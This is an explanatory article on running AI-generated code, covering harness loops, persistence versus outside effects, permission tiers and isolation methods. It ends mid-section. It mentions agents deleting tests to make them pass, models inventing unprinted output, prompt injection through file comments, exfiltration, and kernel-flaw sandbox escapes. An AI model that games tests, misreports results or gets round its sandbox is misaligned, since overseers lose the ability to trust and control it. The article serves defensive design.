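# Where AI-generated code runs: disposable sandboxes, lasting workspaces and live systems

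## How code written by a language model gets run

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, some of which is computer code. Many products now run that code immediately, often before anyone has read it. ChatGPT does this when it draws a chart from a spreadsheet. Coding agents, which are language models that work on software over many steps, do it repeatedly. The machine the code runs on determines what the code can read and change, and how much of its work is still there the next day.

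A language model does not run the code it writes. *ChatGPT plugins*, a product announcement OpenAI published in March 2023, states that a language model can only emit text unaided, and that another process must follow any instructions in that text.

### A program of three lines

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, used a school arithmetic question. Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. How many does he have now? Their answer takes the form of a program in the language Python:

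```
tennis_balls = 5
bought_balls = 2 * 3
answer = tennis_balls + bought_balls
```

Suppose a model has just produced these lines. So far they are only text, and neither 6 nor 11 appears in them. Getting 11 requires passing the text to a Python interpreter, a program that reads Python code and carries it out. Gao and colleagues did this, and they left the final answers out of the examples they showed the model because the interpreter would supply them.

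A model can also write "the answer is 11" without running any code, by predicting which words are likely to come next. This guess at the program's output is often right, but on the screen it looks the same as a real result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* that an agent they built may make up the contents of a variable it never printed. Anyone who needs to know whether code ran should therefore check the logs of the software around the model, not the model's own account.

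Code that could do damage also has no effect until something runs it. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a generated command that removes a directory.

### One turn of the cycle

The software around the model is the harness, an ordinary program that passes the model's code on and brings the output back. The machine on which the code runs, real or virtual, is the execution environment. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, write out the loop between them as a short algorithm, which goes like this:

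1. The harness sends the model the task $p$ and the history $h_t$ of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with an action $a_t$, which is text, for instance a command or a program.
2. The harness reads the reply. If the action is "finish", the loop ends. Otherwise the harness passes the action to the execution environment.
3. The environment runs the code and returns an observation $o_t$: whatever the code printed, or the error message if it crashed.
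4. The harness adds both to the history, so that $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$, and calls the model again. If the model never emits "finish", the loop stops after a fixed number of turns.

Cheng and colleagues gave their models only three tools: one that runs any terminal command, one that edits files, and one called "finish". The harness then collects the answer from an agreed file. Commercial services follow the same pattern. *Code execution tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on the Claude models, describes a service that runs the commands in a container (explained below) on the company's side and returns the results to Claude.

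A turn of this loop is one reply from the model. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, warns against equating a turn with a single command. A four-line program can loop over ten thousand files, so a person who approves each turn may approve ten thousand changes with one click, and would have to read the code to know that.

OpenAI's guide says the harness can run in the same environment as the model's code, which is convenient for prototypes, but it favours keeping the two apart, with approvals, audit logs and billing on the harness's side. Separation matters because code that can alter the harness can also alter the approvals and logs.

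### What the code touches

When the interpreter starts on the tennis-ball program, the operating system creates a process, a running program with its own share of memory. To reach the disk or the network, a process normally has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and checks each request against the process's permissions. The kernel only has to give the three-line program some memory and a way to return a number.

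A single line of generated code could write to the file system, the tree of folders and files on the disk, or open a network connection to another computer. If the process can also read a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system, the code can act on that other computer with the rights of the credential's owner. By default, the kernel does not distinguish between code written by an employee and code written by a model. Both get the permissions of the account they run under.

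Engineers therefore put a boundary around the process running the code. A container is a group of processes that has its own file system and, usually, its own network, but shares a kernel with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine is a whole computer imitated in software, with its own kernel. A sandbox is any execution environment that restricts what code can read, write and contact, by whatever technique.

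Readers can't tell much about the restrictions on code from the word "sandbox" alone. Cheng and colleagues use it for a container running Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, in which the code can use the internet freely. OpenAI used it in its 2023 announcement for an environment with no internet access.

### From a single answer to a day's work

The earliest of these systems ran code only to get arithmetic right. In November 2022, Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues published much the same idea, which was to have the model write a program and run it to do the calculation. A Python loop can repeat an addition reliably, whereas a model that reasons in words has to get each step right itself. Chen and colleagues point out that errors compound in long calculations. If each addition succeeds nine times in ten, fifty in a row succeed with probability $0.9^{50}$, about half of one per cent.

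Gao and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, by replacing one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, solved 23.1% of the altered problems when it reasoned in words and 61.2% when it wrote programs. The researchers also compared its reasoning in words on 25 problems before and after the change. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them, so the model failed mostly because it got the arithmetic wrong, not because the large numbers confused it.

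At this stage, researchers wanted the code only to calculate an answer, not to change anything. Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished, and did not return the result to the model. They mention that results could be fed back, but left this out for simplicity. Chen and colleagues did feed results back for one set of multiple-choice questions. In one example, a program calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model converts this figure into a time of day and picks an option. An ordinary interpreter can do more than arithmetic, so Chen and colleagues barred the generated programs from importing any modules (ready-made packages of code) except a few they had chosen. They acknowledge that this was a brute-force measure and might not suit other tasks.

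ChatGPT's Code Interpreter let code written by the model work on users' files. OpenAI announced it in March 2023 and opened it to all subscribers of the paid Plus plan that July, as Search Engine Journal reported. Users could upload files and download the results, and each run could build on the one before, so a file changed in one run stayed changed for the next. OpenAI described the session as persistent, but it lasted no longer than the conversation, and its disk space was temporary, so everything stored there was eventually lost. The code could not change anything outside the session. OpenAI blocked internet access and capped each session's resources, and accepted that this made the tool less useful. Separate plugins, each with its own list of operations, handled tasks such as booking a flight or ordering food.

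That separation has since weakened. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison described a ChatGPT tool that fetches a file from a public web address and saves it in the container. Anthropic's container still has no internet access, but a version of its tool dated January 2026 lets code inside the sandbox call other tools, which means the code can send email if one of those tools can.

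The idea of calling tools from code is older than these products. In a 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 in which language models wrote programs to control robots and game characters, typically using commands the researchers had specified beforehand. Agents in 2024 still mostly acted by naming a tool from the developer's list and supplying its values in a fixed text format such as JSON. Wang and colleagues proposed a method called CodeAct, in which the agent instead writes Python for every action it takes in its environment. They compared code with plain-text and JSON actions on 17 models, using 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns on average with code. Twelve of the 17 models did best, or tied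 for best, with code. However, most of the open models solved almost nothing in any format, so the evidence for code comes mainly from the stronger models.

For someone deciding where code should run, those percentages matter less than the change in the action space, which is everything an agent can do with the code, permissions and connections it has. A developer can read through a list of tools to see what an agent is able to do, but an agent that acts by writing code can do whatever the environment allows, which nobody has written down. In one run from Cheng and colleagues, a model had to predict properties of molecules from their names alone. The first chemistry package it installed failed to load. By turn 18 it had installed Java, a different programming platform that no developer had listed among its tools, then fetched another chemistry library and used it to convert the names.

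This freedom does not always improve results. Cheng and colleagues report gains of up to 15.5 percentage points from giving models such an environment, but with it GPT-5 scored 6.8 points lower in biomedicine and the smallest model they tried scored 13.5 points lower in mathematics.

The last step came with coding agents, which work in a repository, the store that holds a software project's files and the record of every change to them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to add a feature to a large repository, run the project's tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal that the project adopt the change. Such work can take hours. OpenAI's guide *Sandbox Agents* describes how to build workspaces for it. A workspace can start with a repository already in it, the agent can install packages and start services there,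 and after a pause for human review the work resumes where it stopped. A saved copy of the workspace can also be used to start a new one.

Here, for the first time in this history, the purpose of running the code is to make a lasting change. The pull request is also an external effect, a change outside the execution environment, and opening one usually requires a credential. If the project's maintainers accept it, the model's code becomes part of software that other people run.

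### Why the code does not deserve trust

In 2023, OpenAI named mistaken actions, misaligned actions and prompt injection among the dangers of connecting a model to tools. These dangers have different causes, so it helps to distinguish them.

Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the model had assigned a wrong value to a variable, in 33% the logic of the calculation was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the remaining 5% correct after all. A program with a wrong value can run without raising an error, so the feedback in step four of the cycle, which catches crashes, misses this kind of mistake. In 2022 the result was a wrong number, but the same mistake in a program that deletes old folders would delete the wrong folder. Newer models make fewer mistakes. With Chen and colleagues' method, Codex solved 71.6% of GSM8K and GPT-4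 solved 97.2%.

A model can also do what the task literally asks in a way nobody intended. An agent told to make a failing test pass, for example, can delete the test. Cheng and colleagues faced a similar risk in their experiments, because a model with internet access can look up the answers to published exam questions. They reworded the problems and manually checked a sample of runs to see whether the reasoning was genuine. No error message will reveal such shortcuts either, and a more capable model may still take them. The persistence that got the chemistry names converted would equally help a model get around a restriction. Wang and colleagues mentioned the extreme case, in which an agent breaks out of its sandbox and does harm by cyberattack, but their description of it as belonging to "Sci-Fi movies" is now outdated.

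Text from other people can also contain prompt injections, which an agent reads as data but follows as instructions. The harness adds every observation to the history from which the model produces its next action, so the user's request sits alongside the contents of a web page or a comment in somebody's file. If the comment contains an order, the model may carry it out. Before OpenAI launched plugins, its testers found that plugins without safeguards could perform such injections and send fraudulent email. The tennis-ball set-up carried hardly any risk of this, because no output returned to the model and an attacker would have had to write the question. Uploaded files made such attacks easier. An agent working in a large repository reads text by hundreds of strangers, some of it in packages that the agent installed a few turns earlier.

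The kernel checks a program's permissions but not the reason for its actions, so a permitted deletion goes through whether the model mistook the folder, took a shortcut or followed an instruction in a stranger's comment. Reading the code beforehand does not always show which of these happened, so the limits on an execution environment have to hold in all three cases. How tight the limits need to be depends on what the job requires the code to change.

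## Sorting a job by what survives it and what it changes outside

An execution environment is ephemeral if its operator deletes it, with everything in it, when the run or session ends. It is persistent if something is still there afterwards, such as files, installed software, a running process or a scheduled job. An ephemeral environment is not necessarily safer than a persistent one. A script that runs for four seconds in a container that then disappears can still send an email that nobody can recall, while a persistent workspace can keep files on disk for months without ever having a network connection.

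"Ephemeral" and "persistent" only describe what happens to the machine. Judging a job takes separate answers to two questions:

1. Does the run leave anything in the execution environment for a later run to find?
2. Does the run change anything outside the execution environment?

An email also outlasts the run, but in somebody's inbox, so it belongs under the second question. With the questions defined this way, neither answer determines the other, and four combinations are possible.

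### One firm, four jobs

Suppose a furniture shop has a file of last month's 1,000 orders. Each row holds the customer's email address, the date the shop promised and the date the furniture arrived. The arrival date is blank for 100 overdue orders that have not come yet. The shop gives its agent four jobs, one for each combination:

- (a) Work out the average delivery delay and report it.
- (b) Do the same, and keep the cleaned data and the script for tomorrow.
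- (c) Write and run a one-off script that emails the 100 customers who are still waiting.
- (d) Install a job that runs every night and emails whoever is waiting then.

| Job | What remains in the environment | Who is affected | What deleting the environment undoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Average only | Nothing | Whoever relies on the number | Nothing, since the number has already left |
| (b) Average, files kept | Cleaned data, the script, any packages the agent installed | Whoever uses the files next, and the customers whose addresses are in them | The files, though not decisions people have already based on them |
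| (c) One-off emails | Nothing | 100 customers, and the staff who answer their replies | None of the emails |
| (d) Nightly emails | The script, the schedule, a mail credential | Everyone whose order runs late from now on | Future emails, if the schedule is inside the environment, but none of those already sent |

Job (a) looks harmless enough to ignore. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) contrasts chatbots, whose unsafe behaviour is usually harmful text, with agents, which can leak private data, overwrite files or set off effects in other systems. The agent in job (a) writes and runs a program, but its only output is text, so by that distinction it is still close to a chatbot.

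Text can do damage when somebody acts on it, though. Say the 900 orders that arrived were two days late on average, and the 100 missing ones are already twenty days late. A script that skips rows with a blank date will report an average of 2 days. Counting the missing orders as of today gives

$$\frac{900 \times 2 + 100 \times 20}{1000} = 3.8 \text{ days.}$$

Neither version of the script produces an error message. A manager who reads "2 days" may renew a contract with a delivery company she would otherwise have dropped.

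She might at least wonder why the figure is so low, which a program would not do. If the shop's website shows the average as a delivery estimate, or another program pays compensation whenever the average exceeds three days, the calculation has effects outside its environment even though that environment had no outside connections. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives a similar supply-chain example in which an agent makes up an inventory figure and later steps order too much or too little stock. It therefore makes sense to sort a job together with whatever acts on its answer automatically, so that a calculation feeding a payment program with nobody in between counts as a payment job.

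Having a person check the output before it is used can keep a job in category (a). The same framework describes a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC in which agents read customers' tax and company documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff validate the memo, and the system makes no decisions about customers. This check works only if staff compare the memo with the documents, since a memo with a wrong figure can read as smoothly as a correct one.

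In job (b), mistakes carry over. The script that skipped the blank rows today will skip them tomorrow, and by then people may have stopped checking it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable procedures for agents, distinguishes plans, which an agent typically makes for a single session, from skills, which persist across sessions and which the agent can call again. The shop's script is becoming a skill. The survey cites a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. The 1.3-point drop is small and may not mean much, but the large gap between the two figures is a good reason for someone to read the script before the shop keeps it.

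Job (b) also keeps the customers' addresses for longer. IMDA counts access to sensitive data as a risk, which is greater if the agent has persistent memory that can store the data across sessions. Calculating the average doesn't require addresses, and if the shop removes that column before handing over the file, the agent can neither keep nor leak them.

After job (c) the environment is as empty as after job (a), but a hundred emails are in inboxes the shop does not control. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as an action an agent can only make up for, for instance by sending a correction. Deleting the environment can make matters worse. If the script crashes after 60 messages and the container is deleted with the only list of who has received one, the shop cannot finish the job without risking emailing some customers twice and others not at all, unless the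 mail service kept its own log. Code that changes something outside its environment should therefore store a record of those changes outside it.

Job (d) runs without the model. The operating system's scheduler starts the script each night, so the model has no chance to notice something odd and nobody has a chance to refuse. Whoever approves the installation is therefore approving every later run. With 100 people waiting on an average night, the script sends 36,500 emails a year. A customer whose sofa is twenty days late could get twenty of them. Persistence prevents harm here, because the script can avoid these repeats only if it keeps a list, from one night to the next, of the people it has already emailed.

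Deleting the environment stops job (d) only if the schedule is inside it. An agent with the right credentials could instead have set up the job on one of the shop's servers. That would be a change outside the environment, and the emails would continue after the environment was deleted. Before approving the job, the shop should know where the schedule is and who can switch it off.

### What each job makes possible

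The descriptions of the four jobs only cover what the agent is supposed to do. What it could do instead depends on its action space. Let $C$ be the actions the agent's commands can express, $P$ those that the permissions of its account and credentials allow, and $R$ those that involve only systems it can reach. An action is possible only if it is in all three sets, so the action space is

$$A = C \cap P \cap R.$$

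Python comes with a module for sending email, for example, so even in job (a) the agent has the necessary command, but it can't send anything without a network connection. A reviewer can therefore learn little about what the agent can do from a list of the installed software. Removing an action from any one of the three sets rules it out.

The formula is limited because it applies to one action at a time, at one moment. Reading the customer file and contacting an outside website are each harmless alone, but an agent that can do both can send the file to the website. Actions can also enlarge the action space. If the agent finds a password in a file it is allowed to read, it gains new permissions.

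In the shop's four jobs the commands are much the same, since each job runs Python. The differences lie in what the agent may touch and what it can reach:

- In job (a) it may read a copy of the order file and write to temporary disk space. It can reach nothing else.
- Job (b) adds storage that a later run will read. This matters more if the later run has wider permissions. If the shop reuses the workspace for job (c) next week, everything in it will be there when the mail credential arrives, including a faulty script or a stranger's text that the agent saved. A kept workspace needs sorting again each time it gets a new permission.
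- Job (c) adds the mail server and a credential for it. The task is to send one message to 100 people, but an ordinary mail credential allows any message to any address, in the shop's name.
- Job (d) has the same reach as job (c) for an indefinite time. The credential has to stay valid and sit where the script can read it. The agent also needs permission to create schedules, which it could use to schedule something else.

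The shop could keep job (c) but limit what the agent can do by building a small service that accepts an order number, looks up the address and sends a fixed message, at most once per order. The agent could still pick the wrong customers, but it could not write to anyone without an order or change the wording.

Adding "email only customers who are waiting" to the agent's instructions makes some actions less likely but doesn't change the action space. IMDA separates action space from autonomy, which is how far an agent can decide for itself how to pursue a goal. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA gives the example of a software agent that may browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step. Another agent may search and read any file without asking, but cannot write to files or reach external systems. The agent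 that needs approval has less autonomy but a larger action space, so it can do more damage than the other if its approver stops paying attention.

For this reason IMDA prefers access controls, which stop an agent from calling a tool, to prompts that tell it not to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives another reason for this preference, which is that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models are as chatbots. If so, a model's good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave once it has a mail credential.

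### Where published guidance draws the line

The advice to limit the action space goes back at least to 2023, when OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* included a section on constraining it and requiring approval. OpenAI argued that users should authorise some decisions, such as large and irreversible financial transactions, because these may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. It thought other actions, such as controlling weapons, might be best ruled out altogether. It also suggested that agents "time out" at intervals until a person reviews and reauthorises them, so that they don't run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. A time-out would interrupt an agent in a long session, but it would not stop job (d), whose script no longer needs the agent, unless it also covered whatever the agent had installed.

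OpenAI saw a weakness in its own proposal. An agent that cannot take some action but is allowed to send email might persuade a person to take the action instead. OpenAI proposed restricting agents' contact with the outside world to monitored channels, and it doubted that the sandboxes of the time could contain highly capable agents. An agent that can only send email therefore does not have a small action space, because the people who read the email have permissions of their own. The same is true to a lesser degree of job (a), since a person reads its answer.

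A more detailed scheme comes from Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of systems in which agents act through code. They describe three tiers of permission:

- **Read-only:** the agent may browse a repository, retrieve documents, inspect code without running it and analyse logs.
- **Sandbox-edit:** it may also change files, run tests and temporarily install packages, all inside an isolated workspace.
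- **Full access:** this covers the network, credentials, commands that deploy software or publish packages, destructive operations on the file system and changes to a repository's recorded history.

Fu and colleagues want mandatory human approval for actions in the full-access tier, because the consequences can extend beyond the sandbox.

The shop's job (a) belongs in the sandbox-edit tier with job (b) because the agent has to run a program to get the average, even though the job sounds read-only. Jobs (c) and (d) require full access because both need the network and a credential. The tiers are thus a reasonable guide to whether a job can change anything outside, but a poor guide to what it leaves behind. A firm that relied on them alone would ask for human approval of both a single batch of emails and a nightly batch, and the approver could not tell from the tier how different those requests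 are.

The full-access tier is also very broad. Downloading a public timetable and replacing the shop's website both need the network, so both would require approval. An approver who sees mostly requests to download timetables may soon stop reading them. OpenAI pointed out in 2023 that people who must approve many decisions have to make each one quickly and are less able to consider it properly.

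Fu and colleagues also propose that, before anything runs, the agent's plan should name the relevant files, the checks it will perform, the points it can roll back to and any risky operations. Two more lines could record what will remain after the run and who outside will notice it.

IMDA's framework comes closer to covering both questions. The first version appeared in January 2026, and MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, presents it as guidance for organisations. Version 1.5, from May 2026, defines action space by the tools an agent may use and its permissions on them. It also covers which systems those tools can affect (sandboxes only, the organisation's own systems, or external ones), whether the agent can write to them or only read, and how easily someone could reverse its changes. It contrasts a meeting, which an agent can easily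 reschedule, with an email to someone outside the organisation. Persistence gets much less attention, appearing in the table of risk factors only under sensitive data, as the danger that an agent will store such data from one session to the next. Job (d) would still rank as risky, mainly because it sends email, but the fact that it never stops would hardly affect the ranking.

The framework includes a worked example from the company Dayos. Dayos scored each type of request to its internal IT desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of the tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. Another 30%, such as corrections to the way two systems exchange data, need an engineer's approval. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which includes production deployments,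 security changes and changes to permissions.

Dayos classes everything in the automated tier as reversible and audits a sample every two weeks. That seems optimistic for access requests. The company can withdraw access it should not have granted, but it can't take back what the person has already read, and two weeks between audits leaves time to read a lot. The line between an access request and a change to permissions, which Dayos puts in its most restricted tier, is also unclear. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but doesn't count the agent's mistakes, so it is better evidence that a firm can sort its jobs this way than that Dayos sorted them correctly.

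The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, is less useful for sorting individual jobs. Its glossary defines an AI agent partly through examples of what one can do, including creating files and taking actions on the web. A file may remain after the run and a web action may change something outside, but the definition doesn't separate the two. The report is explicitly not prescriptive, so a reader who wants a rule will need the Singapore framework or Fu and colleagues.

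Vendors have been slow to adopt such limits, or at least to document them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, lists eight that limit their tools' permissions and action space, nine with documented sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation, and nine with no documented guardrails. Of the 13 enterprise agents, seven offer options for setting up guardrails but no sandboxing or containment. These figures cover only what companies have published, so some agents may have undocumented limits. Buyers can't rely on those, however, and a firm that buys an enterprise agent should expect to sort jobs itself.

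### Signs of a misfiled job

The clearest warning sign is a "calculation" that needs a password, because working out an average should not require the right to act on another system. The password may have an innocent purpose, such as letting the agent read the orders from a database. In that case the harness can fetch the rows and give the agent a copy, or the shop can issue a read-only credential. If neither would be enough, the job does more than calculate, and someone should find out what else it does before running it.

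Other signs are easier to miss:

- A "one-off" script creates a schedule or leaves a process running in the background. It may belong with job (d), whatever its author called it.
- A "temporary" workspace contains something people would miss. It has become persistent without anyone deciding that it should, and probably without anyone checking what is in it.
- A "read-only" job runs under an account that can also write. The task is read-only but the action space isn't, and a mistake or an injected instruction can use the difference.
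- An agent "only drafts" messages, but another program sends the drafts without anyone opening them. The shop should treat this as job (c).

Two questions help sort jobs that are not on the list. The first is whether anyone would lose something they need if the environment were deleted as soon as the run ended. If so, the job is persistent. The second is whether running the job twice by accident would have an extra effect outside the environment. A second run of the email script would put another message in each of 100 inboxes, but calculating the average again would just give the same number.

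The second experiment misses some changes. If a script marks the 100 overdue orders as "delayed" in the shop's live order system, running it again changes nothing, because the orders are already marked. But the first run changed what customers see when they look up their orders. For a job like that, it is better to ask what would be different if the script had never run.

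## Choosing the isolation around the code

Once the shop knows what a job is supposed to change, it has to decide how hard it should be for the code to change anything else. It helps to know what enforces each boundary, because code that defeats that mechanism can reach whatever the boundary protects. It also helps to know what the code still shares with the host, the machine that runs the execution environment.

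The most important shared part is usually the kernel. A program makes a system call to have the kernel do something, such as open a file. Linux has several hundred of these calls, and a flaw in the code behind any of them could let a program get around the kernel's rules.

### From restricted interpreters to virtual machines

The lightest boundary is a restricted interpreter, which runs the code but blocks certain operations. Chen and colleagues, for example, barred their generated programs from importing most modules. The interpreter and the code share one process, so if a dangerous operation is left unblocked, the code may get all the permissions of that process.

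WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs originally meant for web browsers, is stricter. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and call only the functions that the surrounding program gives it. The shop could use it for job (a), the average delay, by handing over the order data and a function for returning a number. The software that enforces these limits still runs on the host's kernel, though, and a bug in that software could expose the process around it. Packages that contain compiled code also need a version built for WebAssembly, so an agent can't install just any package.

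In an operating-system sandbox, the host's kernel enforces limits that the harness sets before the code starts. These limits determine which files, network connections and system calls the process may use. On a Mac, the mechanism is called Seatbelt. On Linux, Landlock restricts files and network ports, seccomp filters system calls, and a small tool called bubblewrap gives a process its own limited view of the file system. None of these needs administrator rights, so they suit a developer's laptop.

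In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a sandbox of this type from Landlock and seccomp. It did what the policy required in ten checks, such as an attempt to read a file outside the permitted folders. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but not that nobody can get around them. They exclude kernel flaws from the threats they consider and recommend a small virtual machine where hostile code from different customers shares a machine.

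Their design can run a job as a chain of stages with different permissions, which would suit the shop. One stage could read the full order file, remove the email addresses and pass the rest to a second stage, which runs the agent's script and cannot open the file. Wang and Zheng caution that the sandbox doesn't check what flows between stages. An instruction injected into an order comment would reach the second stage with the rest of the data.

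Like an operating-system sandbox, a container relies on the host's kernel. Namespaces, which limit what a process can see, give the container its own file system and network, and control groups cap its memory and processor time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls isolation with Docker, a popular container system, the most common approach for running agents' code. One reason is that containers use little memory. Cheng and colleagues' containers each used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at peak, so 512 of them took up only 5% of one large server's memory.

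A container isn't necessarily stronger than a well-configured operating-system sandbox, because the host's kernel enforces both. The container's advantage is mostly that it starts with its own files and includes the host's only if somebody adds them. An operating-system sandbox runs on the user's real file system, so a mistake in its rules exposes real documents. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single kernel flaw can be enough to escape from either.

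gVisor, developed at Google, puts a second kernel in between, which runs as an ordinary program. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*, describe how it works. gVisor intercepts the code's system calls and passes them to a component called Sentry, which carries them out itself using only a small subset of the host's calls. A filter blocks the rest. Requests for files go through another process, Gofer. An attacker who took over Sentry would therefore still face the filter and Sentry's own restrictions.

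gVisor still relies on the host's kernel, and *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates its isolation below that of a virtual machine for this reason. According to *Mewz* (2024), gVisor starts faster and needs less memory than a virtual machine, but intercepting system calls slows the program down. Installing a package with thousands of small files makes many more of these calls than running a script that reads one file and works out an average.

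A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that exploits a flaw in that kernel is still inside the machine. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, confines the code with help from the processor. The code shares the hardware and the hypervisor with the host, and it reaches the outside through emulated devices such as a disk and a network card. Firecracker keeps these devices to a minimum, and Van Rijn and Rellermeyer count seven, compared with more than 40 in QEMU, an older general-purpose system. Kata Containers runs an ordinary container inside a small virtual machine, so developers can keep their existing container images (packaged file systems).

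Moore and Zenla (2025) object in *Goldilocks Isolation* that Firecracker depends on KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, so the host's kernel still has to be secure. They work for Edera, which sells a rival system, but this limited objection is correct.

Virtual machines also need more resources to run. *Quark* (2023), a paper by the developers of another rival, reports that Kata used 184.3 MB of extra memory around a tiny container. If that figure held for Cheng and colleagues' 512 containers, it would nearly double their memory use. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a web-server test found that Kata had the lowest throughput of the three systems compared at almost every file size. Firecracker and Kata also usually need processor features that many rented cloud servers don't provide, because those servers are virtual machines themselves.

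### Does a stronger boundary stop more?

The order from weak to strong is not fully settled. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer, university researchers with no product to sell, measured how heavily each platform used the host's kernel. gVisor and Kata used it more than ordinary containers did, so by this measure they had the larger attack surface. The researchers concluded that the advantage of gVisor and Kata could only come from defence in depth, meaning that an attacker has to get through several layers.

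Counting system calls probably understates how well virtual machines isolate code, because the count doesn't separate calls the untrusted code makes itself from calls the hypervisor makes on its behalf. The products have also changed since 2021.

Red Hat tried an actual kernel attack in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (July 2026). Its engineers set up the same coding agent in a Kata virtual machine, in an operating-system sandbox with a network filter (NVIDIA's OpenShell), and in both together. They then attacked each set-up in two ways:

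| Set-up | Sending secrets to an outside server | Exploiting a kernel flaw made public in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine only | Data leaked | Blocked |
| Operating-system sandbox only | Blocked | Host compromised |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

Red Hat sells the Kata-based product and chose one attack for each gap, so the table is weak evidence of how often either defence would hold. It does show that a virtual machine doesn't include the protections of a weaker sandbox. If a virtual machine has open network access, code inside it can send out the shop's customer list as easily as code on a laptop could.

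### How long the code has to wait

Published start-up times are hard to compare because some cover only the boot of a small virtual machine and others cover the whole wait until the code can run. The best independent figures come from *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the University of Illinois. On a machine that had none of its files, a container that needed three large Python packages took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. Restoring a snapshot (a saved copy of a running environment's memory) with one of the packages already loaded took less than half a second.

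| What starts | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Sandlock) | About 0.006 s | Wang and Zheng, testing their own tool |
| Docker container | About 0.26 s | Wang and Zheng, same test |
| Docker container | 0.38 s | Moore and Zenla, testing a competitor |
| Firecracker virtual machine, boot only | Under 0.2 s | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, on the hosted service E2B; treat as a seller's figure |
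| Container in an Edera virtual machine | About 1.1 s | Moore and Zenla, testing their own product |
| Container, nothing downloaded yet | 17.4 s | Sivaraman and colleagues, independent of sandbox sellers |
| Snapshot with one package loaded | 0.29–0.42 s | Sivaraman and colleagues |

Wang and Zheng also list start-up times of about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but they describe measurements only for Sandlock and Docker. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer found that containers generally started fastest, while the start-up time of virtual machines depended heavily on the type of machine the hypervisor emulated.

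Going by the table, choosing a virtual machine over a container adds less than a second, while a missing package can add fifteen. Preparing the packages in advance only partly solves this. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the agent imported new packages after its first turn in 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions they studied. *SpecBox* (2026) proposes using the time the model spends writing to start the environment it will probably need next.

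Wang and Zheng argue that agents may run dozens of commands a minute, which makes even a container's start-up time noticeable. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each would add about eight seconds of waiting per minute. The harness can avoid most of that by starting one container per session and running every command in it. Even the total delay may not matter much, since executing code took up 2.3% of the time when Cheng and colleagues ran a DeepSeek model in their containers.

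Once the code is running, the boundary hardly slows pure calculation. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer had each platform re-encode a video, and most took about 65 seconds. The slowdowns were in memory, networking and disk access. So speed is a poor reason to pick a weaker boundary for jobs like the shop's.

### Inside or outside: where to put the harness

The harness can run inside the same boundary as the model's code or outside it. Running it inside means there is only one environment to start and delete. But the code might then alter the harness's approvals and logs, or read its credential for the model service.

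When the harness runs outside the sandbox, those things stay out of the code's reach. OpenAI recommends this placement partly because the harness can then keep the information needed to recover a run, while the sandbox gets only narrow credentials. If the container crashes, the harness still has a record of where the work stopped.

A harness outside the boundary has its own weaknesses. It runs on a machine with real permissions and processes everything the code sends back. If it can also run commands without the sandbox, an attacker can try to make it do so through an injected instruction.

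When the harness and the code run in separate environments, they also need a connection. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a small server inside the container receives commands over the network from a controller on the host (Rombaut, 2026, *Inside the Scaffold*). The developers can check what crosses that connection, which is harder when the harness and the code share an environment.

Podala Narasimha also confines the harness. The agent runs in a restricted environment without direct access to the systems it manages. Separate tool servers hold the credentials, and a gateway checks each request before it reaches them. Code that the model writes runs in another sandbox, which has no credentials. The design assumes that an attacker has already taken full control of the agent. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so only argument supports the design. If the shop used it, neither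 the email script nor the harness could read the mail password.

### Anthropic's three products

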